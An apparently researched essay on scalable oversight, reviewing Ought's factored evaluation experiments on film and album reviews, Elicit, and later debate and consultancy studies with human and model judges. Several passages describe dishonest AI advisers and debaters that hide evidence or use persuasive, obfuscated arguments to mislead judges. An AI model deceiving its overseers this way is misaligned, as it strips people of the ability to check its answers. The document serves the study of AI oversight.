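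These are good reasons to study evaluation, but it is a less ambitious project. Factored generation was meant to show that small pieces of human thinking can add up to answers that no individual could produce, whereas factored evaluation takes its answers from somewhere else. The Sudoku argument also applies only where checking an answer is easier than producing one, and in the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described the following year, even an expert can't locate the error.

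Ought expected practical systems to combine the two methods, and it returned to generation once language models could replace the human workers. In 2022 it released a Python library for writing and debugging programs that combine many calls to a language model. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe how a person can improve such a program by finding the step that fails, then dividing it further or giving it more context. They applied this to questions about scientific papers. They say dividing up the work makes a model's reasoning easier to inspect, but may need supporting tools to compete with asking the model directly.

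### An album review that nobody may read

By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending over 150 hours a week on Ought's evaluation experiments, more than all the experiments of late 2018 had taken in total. Ought recruited contractors at $25 an hour and let them take their turns at any time of day. It expected language skills to matter more than mathematical ones.

The main question was usually what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. A judge had to choose between answers from two experts who had read the review, one honest and one trying to pass off a wrong answer. The judge could read at most 650 characters, and so never saw the full review, but could ask the experts up to six questions. For each question, a new judge chose between the experts' two replies in the same way, until some judge could decide without asking anything. The experts could lie about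 everything except quotations from the review and where those quotations appeared in it.

Ought had hoped to avoid large trees but still ended up with them. If every judge asks all six questions, three levels contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on a tree for more than two months and completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions without reaching a final decision. Ought then introduced a version in which the experts agree to follow only one path through the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. With three levels, this leaves at most three subquestions. This version also makes the game very similar to debate, since the honest expert has to know which path leads to the error.

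Careless mistakes were another problem, because one wrong decision could let the dishonest expert win the whole tree. Ought began to look at giving the same task to several people and taking a vote. If each person is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, for three times the work. Voting helps much less when a misleading reply fools everyone in the same way.

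Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as participants competed. Some did, but many worked only because of the particular rules or because the texts were album reviews. Staff and collaborators proposed more general ones. Christiano and William Saunders, for example, suggested that a judge should always begin by asking the experts how to choose between their answers, and then follow that procedure. Another proposal was to have the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in advance, but none of the strategies seemed sufficient alone.

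In October 2019, Ought said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these reviews. It stopped relying on participants to invent strategies and had its own staff design them, starting with trees only one layer deep. It also began work on Mosaic2, an application that could run factored generation, factored evaluation or debate without new software for each. Its next experiment used film reviews and had participants check an expert's written argument one step at a time.

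## Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's album-review trees kept growing because any judge could ask further questions. For the film reviews, an expert wrote the whole argument before anyone judged it, so the number of steps was fixed in advance. Ought credits versions of this idea to William Saunders, its research intern, who called it "Factored Justification", and to Mati Roy, who helped manage its contractors. A related strategy, Erol Can Akbaba's "Claim Validation", involved splitting each expert's answer into distinct claims and asking for evidence for each.

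Ought published the results in January 2020 in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and others. The method separated some good arguments from bad ones. But judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers.

### Building a claim tree

Each trial went as follows:

1. Ought picked a Roger Ebert film review at random, and an expert read all of it.
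2. The expert wrote a claim about the review, called the root claim, and had to be at least 90% sure that it was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. One example is "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations."
3. The expert argued for the claim, even if it was false, by giving subclaims that supported it and quotations that supported each subclaim. The result is a claim tree.
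4. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals. These were further quotations meant to undermine the steps, for instance by showing that the first expert had taken a line out of context.
5. Judges who had not seen the review each looked at one step and said how likely it was to be valid, from 0% to 100%.

Judges evaluated two kinds of step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was given the quotations. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. A tree with three subclaims therefore has four steps.

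If the quotations establish every subclaim, and the subclaims together establish the root claim, the root claim is true. An argument for a false claim must therefore contain at least one faulty step, and a judge who sees only that step has a chance to notice the error.

Ought made three versions of each tree. The depth-0 version is the root claim alone, which shows what judges would guess without evidence. At depth 1, the judge sees the root claim with quotations for and against it. The depth-2 version includes subclaims.

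A debate judge usually reads the whole exchange before picking a winner. Even in OpenAI's structured debates, where judges ruled only on the last dispute, they could look back at earlier rounds. Ought's judges saw only one step of the argument, so they couldn't notice if a word changed its meaning between steps, but they also couldn't be swayed by a persuasive passage elsewhere.

Ought's judges also checked every step, so nobody had to know in advance where the flaw was, whereas the honest side in a debate must know. Checking every step would help against the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described later that year, but the amount of judging grows with the size of the tree, and the physics arguments in their work were too large to check in full.

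The first expert acts much like the adviser in consultancy, since the judge never hears a rival answer. The second expert is a limited opponent who can quote but not explain.

### From credences to a verdict

At least four people judged each step of the trees in the analysis. Ought turned their answers into a yes or no using two settings, a percentile and a threshold.

The percentile picks one value from the judges' answers. Ought's example is the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. There are three gaps between the four answers, and a quarter of three is 0.75, so the value lies three-quarters of the way from the lowest answer to the next:

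10% + 0.75 × (20% − 10%) = 17.5%

The average of the same four answers is 25%. A low percentile gives more weight to the sceptical judges, and the 50th percentile is the median.

If this value is above the threshold, the step counts as valid. With a threshold of 50%, the step in the example fails. The tree is valid only if every step is, so one invalid step is enough to reject the root claim. Ought calls this "weakest-link" scoring.

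Under this rule, a true claim can easily be rejected. The depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps. If judges passed each sound step 90% of the time, and their errors on different steps were independent, a flawless argument of that length would pass about 64% of the time (0.9^4.2 ≈ 0.64).

Weakest-link scoring also treats every subclaim as necessary. For example, the claim that a critic liked a film might rest on subclaims that the critic praised its acting, script and music. If only the subclaim about the music were wrong, the other two would still be enough to support the claim, but it would fail under Ought's rule.

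Ought measured the verdicts against the opinion of the expert who had written the claim, using three standard figures:

- Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true.
- Recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts, for true and false claims together, that are correct.

Ought cared most about precision, because it considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one.

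### Forty-nine trees and 2,722 judgments

Ought built trees for 51 reviews and says it restricted its analysis to the 49 trees in which every step had at least four judgments. Twenty-four of their root claims were true and 25 were false. The judges gave 2,722 judgments in all, each with a written explanation.

For the main results, Ought looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. It did this separately for each depth, after seeing the data.

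| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Percentile | 72 | 30 | 1 |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The verdicts add up to 51 trees at depth 0, 51 at depth 1 and 49 at depth 2. Ought doesn't explain the two extra trees. They make little difference to the percentages, but the comparison between depths doesn't use exactly the same set of claims.

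The depth-0 judges had no evidence and did no better than chance. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right on 20 of the 51 claims. This means that judges couldn't guess the answers from the wording of the claims or from general knowledge about films.

But the depth-0 column also shows that fitting the percentile and threshold can produce perfect precision even for judges who knew nothing. The fitted combination accepted only two claims, and both happened to be true. Its accuracy was 0.55, barely above the 0.51 from rejecting every claim.

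The precision of 0.91 at depth 2 has better support, but it is based on 11 accepted claims, of which 10 were true. Even if Ought had chosen the settings in advance, this result would be compatible with a long-run precision anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. Ought chose them afterwards, so precision on new trees would probably be lower.

Depth 2 accepted one more true claim than depth 1 and one fewer false one. Ought says that its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. Depth-2 judges may also have had a small advantage, because those who evaluated the root claim could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of quotations and 200 of rebuttals. Some of the extra text was a standard template, so the real difference was smaller.

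This is a weak result for factored cognition, because splitting an argument into steps is meant to do something that a single judge with a few quotations can't. One of Ought's goals for the next experiment was to show a clear advantage for depth 2. It also considered that the two depths might be too similar, in which case only a much deeper tree would show a difference.

### What happens at other settings

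Ought gave three examples of how the depth-2 results change with the settings:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

A precision of 0.60 means four in ten accepted claims are false. Accepting claims at random would give a precision of about 0.49, since 24 of the 49 claims were true. When Ought plotted every combination of percentile and threshold, only a few gave both high precision and high accuracy.

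The settings that worked best are unusual. With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest answer anyone gave. The best depth-2 rule therefore accepts a claim if almost none of the roughly 32 judgments on its tree falls below 23%. This means one judge can effectively reject a claim by rating a step very unlikely to be valid, but a claim can pass even if nobody thinks any of its steps is likely to be valid.

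When any one judge can veto a step, a sound step is more likely to be rejected as more judges see it. Suppose each judge has a 5% chance of misreading a sound step and giving it a very low score. The step passes 81% of the time with four judges, but only 54% of the time with 12. Ought required at least four judges per step but did not control how many more there were, so the same argument could pass or fail depending on how many people judged it.

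Ought had expected to need several judges per step to smooth out occasional mistakes, but the judges disagreed far more than expected, even when they saw the same step and the same evidence. They also tended to believe what they read. The average answer was above 50% for most steps, including those that argued for false claims, so using the average would have let more false claims through. The experts who had written the false claims found them more obviously false than the judges did.

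A simpler comparison gives the best evidence that the judges were finding real flaws. Ought took the 25th percentile of the answers for each step, then found the lowest of these values in each depth-2 tree. The lowest value was below 25% in nine of the 25 trees for false claims, but in only one of the trees for true claims. A gap that large would be unlikely if the judges were guessing, though here too Ought chose the cut-off after seeing the data. The other 16 trees for false claims had no step that looked this weak.

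### High-school activists and a film banned in China

To see why verdicts were wrong, Ought examined the errors at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. It lists nine false claims that the method accepted and 12 true claims that it rejected. (The precision of 0.60 that it reports for these settings fits eight accepted false claims, since 12 out of 20 is 0.60 and 12 out of 21 is 0.57.)

One false claim was that a film features "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and called the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotations could reasonably picture teenagers. Several remarks in the full review show that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, including one that a member of the group has graduated from college.

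Ought describes the general pattern with conditional probabilities. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* the short quotation and *t* the full text of the review. Then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The quotation alone makes the claim seem more likely than not, but the full review makes it very unlikely. The second expert has to correct this impression with a 200-character rebuttal. Sometimes a 300-character quotation would have been enough. In other cases the relevant context was too scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters for any single passage to suffice. Irony and figurative language made this worse, because a judge without the context tends to take them literally.

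The second example concerns a film banned in China. The claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the rest of the world despite the ban. The four subclaims, in shortened form, were:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes the politically charged reaction to it.
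- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Together, the subclaims sound like the root claim, but none of them shows that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The first three subclaims lead the judge to think about politics and the fourth is about the reviewer's excitement, so the judge has to notice that nothing connects the excitement to the politics.

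The second expert could see the gap in the argument but couldn't point it out, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation from the review, and the reviewer had no reason to write that these four statements don't imply the fifth. Under OpenAI's debate rules at the time, a player could object in their own words to how claims fit together, so an honest debater could have made this objection.

The errors also show that the steps were still too hard. Judges had to weigh quotations against rebuttals and notice fine points of wording. Ought found that complexity contributed to eight of the nine accepted false claims, and that judges overlooked missing evidence in eight. Ambiguous or figurative quotations contributed to three, and badly chosen rebuttals to two. In three cases, Ought decided on reflection that the root claim was not necessarily false, so the judges may have been right to accept it.

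### True claims that failed

The most common reason for rejecting a true claim was indirect evidence, which contributed to six of the 12 cases. Ought quotes a paragraph from a film review that describes the main character Ruth's bad encounters: she looks after an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a man revving a smoky pickup truck, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph as a whole gives the impression that the reviewer likes the film, but the reviewer never says so in any one sentence, so an expert who wants to show that the review is positive has nothing short to quote.

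The experts' mistakes contributed to eight of the 12 cases. In five, it wasn't clear that the root claim was true, and in three, the expert had written an unnecessarily specific subclaim. Such a subclaim can fail even when a vaguer one would have supported the root claim just as well, and under weakest-link scoring that failure decides the verdict.

If the trees contained only sound steps and judges' errors were independent, the recall of 0.42 in the main results would mean that judges passed about 81% of sound steps. The real figure may be higher, because some steps in these trees should have failed.

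### Larger trees and better rebuttals

Ought suggested a remedy for each kind of error but hadn't tried any of them. The main one was to let the second expert write rebuttals as claims, with supporting quotations and perhaps a rebuttal of their own. In the first example, the expert could then have written that the activists are adults and quoted the line about the college graduate. Ought also suggested having several people check each root claim before anyone builds a tree for it, and giving experts and judges more training and feedback.

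The remaining remedies were to simplify each step and to use deeper trees, which would give experts room to present indirect evidence. Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree would reliably settle a wider range of claims than a depth-2 tree. It also wanted to evaluate claims about whole collections of books, and eventually to let judges who knew nothing about a field spot-check experts' arguments in it.

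Under weakest-link scoring, a sound argument is much less likely to survive in a deeper tree. An average of 4.2 steps means about 3.2 subclaims for each root claim. If every claim in a depth-5 tree rests on 3.2 others, except at the last level, where claims rest on quotations, the tree has about 152 steps. If judges pass 90% of sound steps, a flawless argument of that size would survive about once in nine million attempts. For it to survive 64% of the time, as in the depth-2 illustration, judges would have to pass 99.7% of sound steps. Simpler steps would presumably produce fewer errors, but the error rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 30. Spot checks would avoid the problem of too many verdicts but leave most steps unchecked.

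Ought also listed weaknesses in the design of the experiment:

- The same expert chose the claim and built the tree, with instructions to choose claims that suit a depth-2 tree. These experts were Ought employees who knew what the experiment was for.
- The claims were close to the text, because small trees can't support anything more distant. The results may not apply to claims that need longer reasoning.
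- Experts without training might be worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones, which would make the judges look better than they are.
- Many judges evaluated several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid this, asked judges whether they had seen related material, and excluded their answers if they had. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree.
- The instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment, and Ought had not fixed the analysis in advance. It had set a threshold based on earlier work, but the new set-up was too different for that threshold to be useful.

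Ought argued that the mixed results were a sign that it hadn't happened to choose an easy set of claims. This is a fair point, but claims chosen to suit the method could still be easier than most. Ought also took the disagreement among judges as evidence that it hadn't explained the task clearly enough, and considered starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. The judges may instead have disagreed because people differ about how much a few short quotations prove, in which case clearer instructions would help less.

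### From human judges to Elicit

Ought never published the follow-up. Evans announced the film-review results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). The post's only comment, which nobody had answered, came years later from Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum. He found the experiments inconclusive and asked whether this had been the last update, what had happened, and what that implied for such schemes.

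On Ought's *Updates* page, the film-review report is the last entry about an experiment with human judges. The next two entries are about $3.8 million in donations and a new focus on forecasting. Ought had found it hard to tell whether an experiment failed because the method was wrong or because the task was badly chosen, and its findings seemed to depend heavily on the task. Building a tool for users would at least provide tasks that people actually needed done.

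Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) describes Elicit as a tool for recording and sharing predictions that rest more on human judgment than on statistical models. Users could break a question into parts, attach notes and probabilities, and see what their stated beliefs implied. At first, people did most of the work. Ought planned to have language models suggest subquestions and, in time, entire decompositions for the user to accept or reject. It expected that exceeding human performance would probably require factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate, but called all three "yet unproven approaches".

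Decomposition also suits forecasting. In Ought's example, the question of whether to spend $10 million on advertisements this month splits into two questions, one about revenue with the advertisements and one about revenue without them.

In December 2020, jungofthewon's post *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* (2020) asked for volunteers to try a tool built on GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. Elicit then became a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Ought kept the theory behind it. In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), reducing long tasks to short ones that make sense independently is still "the fundamental problem to solve". The system's designer could split up the tasks in advance, or the system could split them up as it ran, since splitting up a task is itself a task.

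The results from language models were clearer than those from the film reviews. Reppert and colleagues wrote step-by-step programs for answering questions about scientific papers and compared them with simpler programs on papers set aside for testing. The step-by-step programs raised accuracy from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about research on language processing.

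For the placebo question, the first version of such a program might find the most relevant section of the paper and then extract the answer. If the answer was wrong, a developer could check whether the program had picked the wrong section or extracted the wrong answer from the right one, and then improve that step. For example, the program could first list the paper's experiments and then ask about each separately. Most of the improvement came from helping the model make better use of long texts.

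The developer in this procedure always had the correct answers, whereas the film-review judges had to reach a verdict without them. The 2023 results therefore show that decomposition could make the models of the time more accurate and their mistakes easier to find. They don't test whether people with little context can recognise a false argument. Reppert and colleagues also cite Press and colleagues, who found that even when a language model had answered every subquestion correctly, it still got about 40% of the full questions wrong. This finding is relevant to any method that checks parts separately.

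Judging individual steps has worked well in mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compares feedback on each step of a model's reasoning with feedback on its final result. Feedback on each step led to significantly better performance on a standard set of problems, even when performance was measured by final results. An earlier comparison by Uesato and colleagues, which Reppert and colleagues describe, found that such feedback made reasoning steps correct more often but required more labels from people. Neither comparison tested judges who have to assess a step without knowing the rest. Irony, which can make a step hard to judge out of context, is also much less common in school and competition mathematics than in film criticism.

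Ought stopped active work in September 2023. Ought (2023) announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, also called Elicit, which had raised $9 million and taken on most of the staff. Ought kept a stake in the company and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume its activities if Elicit made a profit.

In 2026, Elicit advertises that it searches more than 138 million papers. It cites individual sentences in its sources to support the claims it generates. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) describes its latest features, which include ways for teams to reuse expert researchers' procedures.

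A generated claim with a supporting sentence looks much like a depth-1 tree from 2020 without the rebuttals. A reader who checks only the cited sentence can make the same mistake as the judge who read about "rich kids", because the rest of the paper may change what the sentence means. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of evidence on AI tools for academic search, Elicit's accuracy at extracting data from papers was imperfect in evaluations and varied with the kind of information, so people should still verify the results.

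## What failures with stand-ins imply for AI oversight

The early experiments used stand-ins for almost every part of debate and factored cognition. People working in ten-minute turns stood in for copies of a model, hidden information stood in for superior skill, and players told to lie stood in for dishonest AI systems. A failure with a stand-in is evidence against the real scheme only if the real scheme shares whatever caused the failure. Researchers disagree about how closely the stand-ins resemble what they replaced, and later studies with language models have settled some of these disagreements better than others.

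### Small human trees and very large machine ones

Some critics of factored cognition thought the poor results of Ought's programming relay were predictable. In iterated amplification, every worker in the tree is a model that imitates a person, so whatever makes it hard for people to divide work should also affect the models. Companies run into this difficulty every day. One engineer gave the example of a product that combines lasers, chips and software. Ten people can design a better one than any of them could alone, but they have to constantly explain things to each other, until each understands much of the whole. The best fix for a laser problem may be a different algorithm, and a chip problem may disappear once someone realises what the customer needs. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would miss such solutions.

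The critics added that decomposition would have to work at almost every step. If an answer depends on 1,000 divisions of a problem, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being good, all of them will be good only 37% of the time. A large tree of workers might also spread persuasive mistakes. A worker far down might ignore the question and send back an urgent message for the person at the top. If workers at each level pass on the most compelling messages they receive, the messages that reach the top may be those people most want to repeat, even if every worker means well.

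Defenders of amplification reply that a tree of models differs greatly from a company. Copies of one model don't compete with each other for advancement. A model can learn an elaborate method once and use it in every position, while a company has to teach its methods to each new employee. The tree can also be far larger. With two subquestions per question, 100 rounds of amplification would approximate a team of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰. Critics find the argument from size weak, because bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow and anyone can claim that a failing method would work at an untested scale.

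The relay changed few minds about amplification. Before anyone had played it, one defender of the method predicted that ten-minute turns would make Shlegeris's cube puzzle take more than 50 times as long, or over 1,500 turns, and that person remained fairly optimistic afterwards. Another researcher accepted that amplification might work even if no group of people ever demonstrates it by, for instance, solving the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them has read. On this view, success in the tests Ought chose would have helped to show that amplification was safe, but failure would prove little.

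This is a fair account of Ought's choices, but if failures by people don't count against amplification, the evidence for it has to come from models. The relay's few successes don't support it much either. According to a second-hand account from a participant, they usually came when one strong programmer ignored the notes and solved the puzzle in a single turn. The defenders' point about shared methods seems the most promising to test, because Ought's players were mostly strangers with little practice, and copies of a trained model would not be.

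### Debates about a hidden story

After 2020, researchers studying debate in language mostly used reading tests, usually drawn from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The questions are written so that a reader can't easily answer them by skimming. The debaters can read the whole story and the judge can't, so the design depends on hidden information, as the digit game did.

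The first results were negative. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. Writers earned 10 cents each time they convinced a judge of a right answer and 50 cents each time they convinced one of a wrong answer, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 crowd workers who could look at the story for 90 seconds. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also saw the quotations, and 71.7% when they also saw both the quotations and the arguments.

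These arguments didn't respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also kept only the better half of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per decision. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% after reading the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

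Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with a more demanding design. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The judge never saw the story but could question both debaters and decide when to stop. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software had checked. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of sessions with a single adviser who defended the wrong answer half the time. The single-adviser sessions were longer.

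In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. The judges, some human and some models, could not read the story.

| Study | Judges | Without arguments | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | People with 90 seconds to read | 73.3 | – | 71.7 |
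| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People with five minutes to read | 74.8 | – | 72.2 |
| Michael and colleagues | People who can't read the story | – | 74 | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues | People who can't read the story | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | Models that can't read the story | 48 | 54 | 76 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. In the first two rows, judges in the "without arguments" column could still see the quotations both sides chose, so their baseline is much harder to beat than the one in the last two rows. The positive and negative results therefore don't contradict each other. Parrish and colleagues found that quotations helped and that adding arguments gave no further benefit. In the later studies, the judge got quotations only through the debaters or the adviser, so some of debate's advantage may come from having two people with opposite motives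 choose the evidence.

### Why a story may be easier to debate than physics

A judge who hasn't read a story lacks facts. The honest debater can supply them by quoting the right passage, which an ordinary reader can understand. The judges in OpenAI's physics debates had the whole problem in front of them but lacked concepts, which quotes from the problem could not have supplied.

Checked quotations also limit what a liar can do. A dishonest debater can choose a misleading passage, but the honest debater knows the surrounding text and can quote that too. Both have read everything that matters, so neither is likely to face an argument whose flaw they can't find. The obfuscated arguments in the physics debates depended on flaws that the honest debater couldn't find.

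Debaters can also run out of story to quote. Michael and colleagues' stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters who each quote 250 new characters per round would reveal a whole story in about 55 rounds. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, acknowledged that in a very long debate the judge could read the quoted story and ignore the arguments. He also said that the approach doesn't work if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. The original debate proposal was meant for such cases, and a test on short stories can't include them.

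Hidden information still has some merit as a model of superior ability, because part of the real gap will be that advanced AI systems know many things their overseers don't. Michael and colleagues also dropped any question that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of context, so the remaining questions take some interpretation. Tasks that rely on a hidden text can also be hard. Ought's film-review judges hadn't read the reviews either, and short quotations often misled them, though they couldn't ask questions as Michael and colleagues' judges could. Khan and colleagues describe access to information as only one way future models may be stronger than their supervisors.

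### Tests with nothing hidden

Bowman's group needed a harder test, so they built GPQA, a set of questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists can answer them, but scientists from other fields usually can't, even after searching the web for half an hour or more. In 2023, models weren't good enough at these questions to debate them.

Kenton and colleagues later tested debate on several kinds of question, with stronger models debating and weaker ones judging. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge, on every kind of question when the adviser was randomly assigned a side. But *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk that reviews this research, describes the results on GPQA and similar tests as disappointing and reports no positive result for debate when there was no text to quote from. It is easier to beat an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half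 the time than to improve on the judge working alone.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One copy of a strong model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle and defended its answer. In the debate condition, another copy acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was right. The baseline was the same defence with no critic.

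They measured success by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. A judge that accepts every answer when 80% are right has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of 0.44. The table shows the change the critic made, in percentage points. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
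|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In one successful case, a program had to build a tree with *n* points whose branches had a given total size, *s*. The program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*. The judge tried the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1 and suggested trying *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which the program should have rejected because the smallest total for three points is 5. The judge worked through the case and changed its verdict.

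In one failure, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result for *n* = 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special case for zero that wasn't in the code, then rejected the objection with high confidence. Irving and Askell had guessed in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability, and these results fit that idea, though they cover just five pairs of models. Elasky and colleagues also found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was hardly better than the judge at this.

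These results are better news for debate than the physics experiments, because the judge lacked skill rather than information. But even a weak judge can often confirm a bug in a program by testing a small counterexample. The physics players found no equivalent for an argument with an error somewhere among dozens of plausible steps. Almost all of the benefit in code and logic also came from the critic's first message. Verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a long debate can narrow a large argument down to its error.

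Elasky and colleagues ran into a different problem with mathematics. In trial debates on recent olympiad questions, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. If a critic exposed one of these steps and the judge rejected the answer because of it, the judge would be wrong. Debate relies on flaws in an argument as evidence against its conclusion, but in these debates they were poor evidence.

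### Advisers and debaters who have to lie

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which an adviser must defend the wrong answer half the time, as a baseline for debate. They meant it to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. In this worst case, the judge faces a model that training has made a skilled deceiver. Consultancy also gives judges a 50% chance of guessing correctly, as in a debate between two answers.

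This may be an unfairly weak baseline, because ordinary assistants aren't wrong half the time and nobody orders them to defend falsehoods. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy. The fairer comparison is "open consultancy", in which the adviser defends the answer it chose. This can work well. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or the people alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also uses open consultancy as its baseline, comparing people who have only such an adviser with people who also receive a simple intervention.

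Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their baseline and didn't tell anyone to lie, so their gains can't come from a weakened baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the same kind of design and calls the critic closer to a verifier than an advocate. But the judges in these tests were models, so how human judges would compare is still unknown.

This arrangement resembles peer review, which someone in Bowman's audience proposed as an alternative to debate. A reviewer looks for faults but doesn't have to defend a position they think is false. Bowman replied that people can usually trust a reviewer to be sincere, but that it would be unwise to assume this of a language model. He thought a criminal trial was a better comparison, because everyone there has suspect motives.

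A debater told to lie may also lie badly. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy. They suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving to be a dangerous adviser, or at arguing to be a useful debater. Their analysis of mistakes gave them reason to expect debate's advantage over consultancy to grow with skill. In 52% of the errors with a human adviser, the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser should do more successfully. The honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation in 46% of the errors in human debates, and such misses should become less common as debaters improve.

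Khan and colleagues tested this prediction by making models more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the improvement helped the right answer more than the wrong one. But when a single adviser argued alone, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

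The result for advisers is less striking than it sounds because the model judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*. A judge who accepts 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones is correct in 54% of cases, which is the figure Khan and colleagues report for consultancy with model judges. A better liar could not mislead such a judge much more often, since it already accepts most wrong answers. The same talk describes a follow-up, led by Samuel Arnesen, which used a better-calibrated judge and trained a Llama model to debate against itself. Debate was still the only method in which judge accuracy rose significantly as the debaters improved.

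In another experiment, described in Bowman's slides, researchers at Anthropic trained Claude 2 models to win debates about hidden stories. The judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78%, and the trained debaters gained 100 Elo points, enough to beat the untrained ones about 64% of the time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports a similar pattern across models of different ability. More capable judges did better, but more capable dishonest debaters did not.

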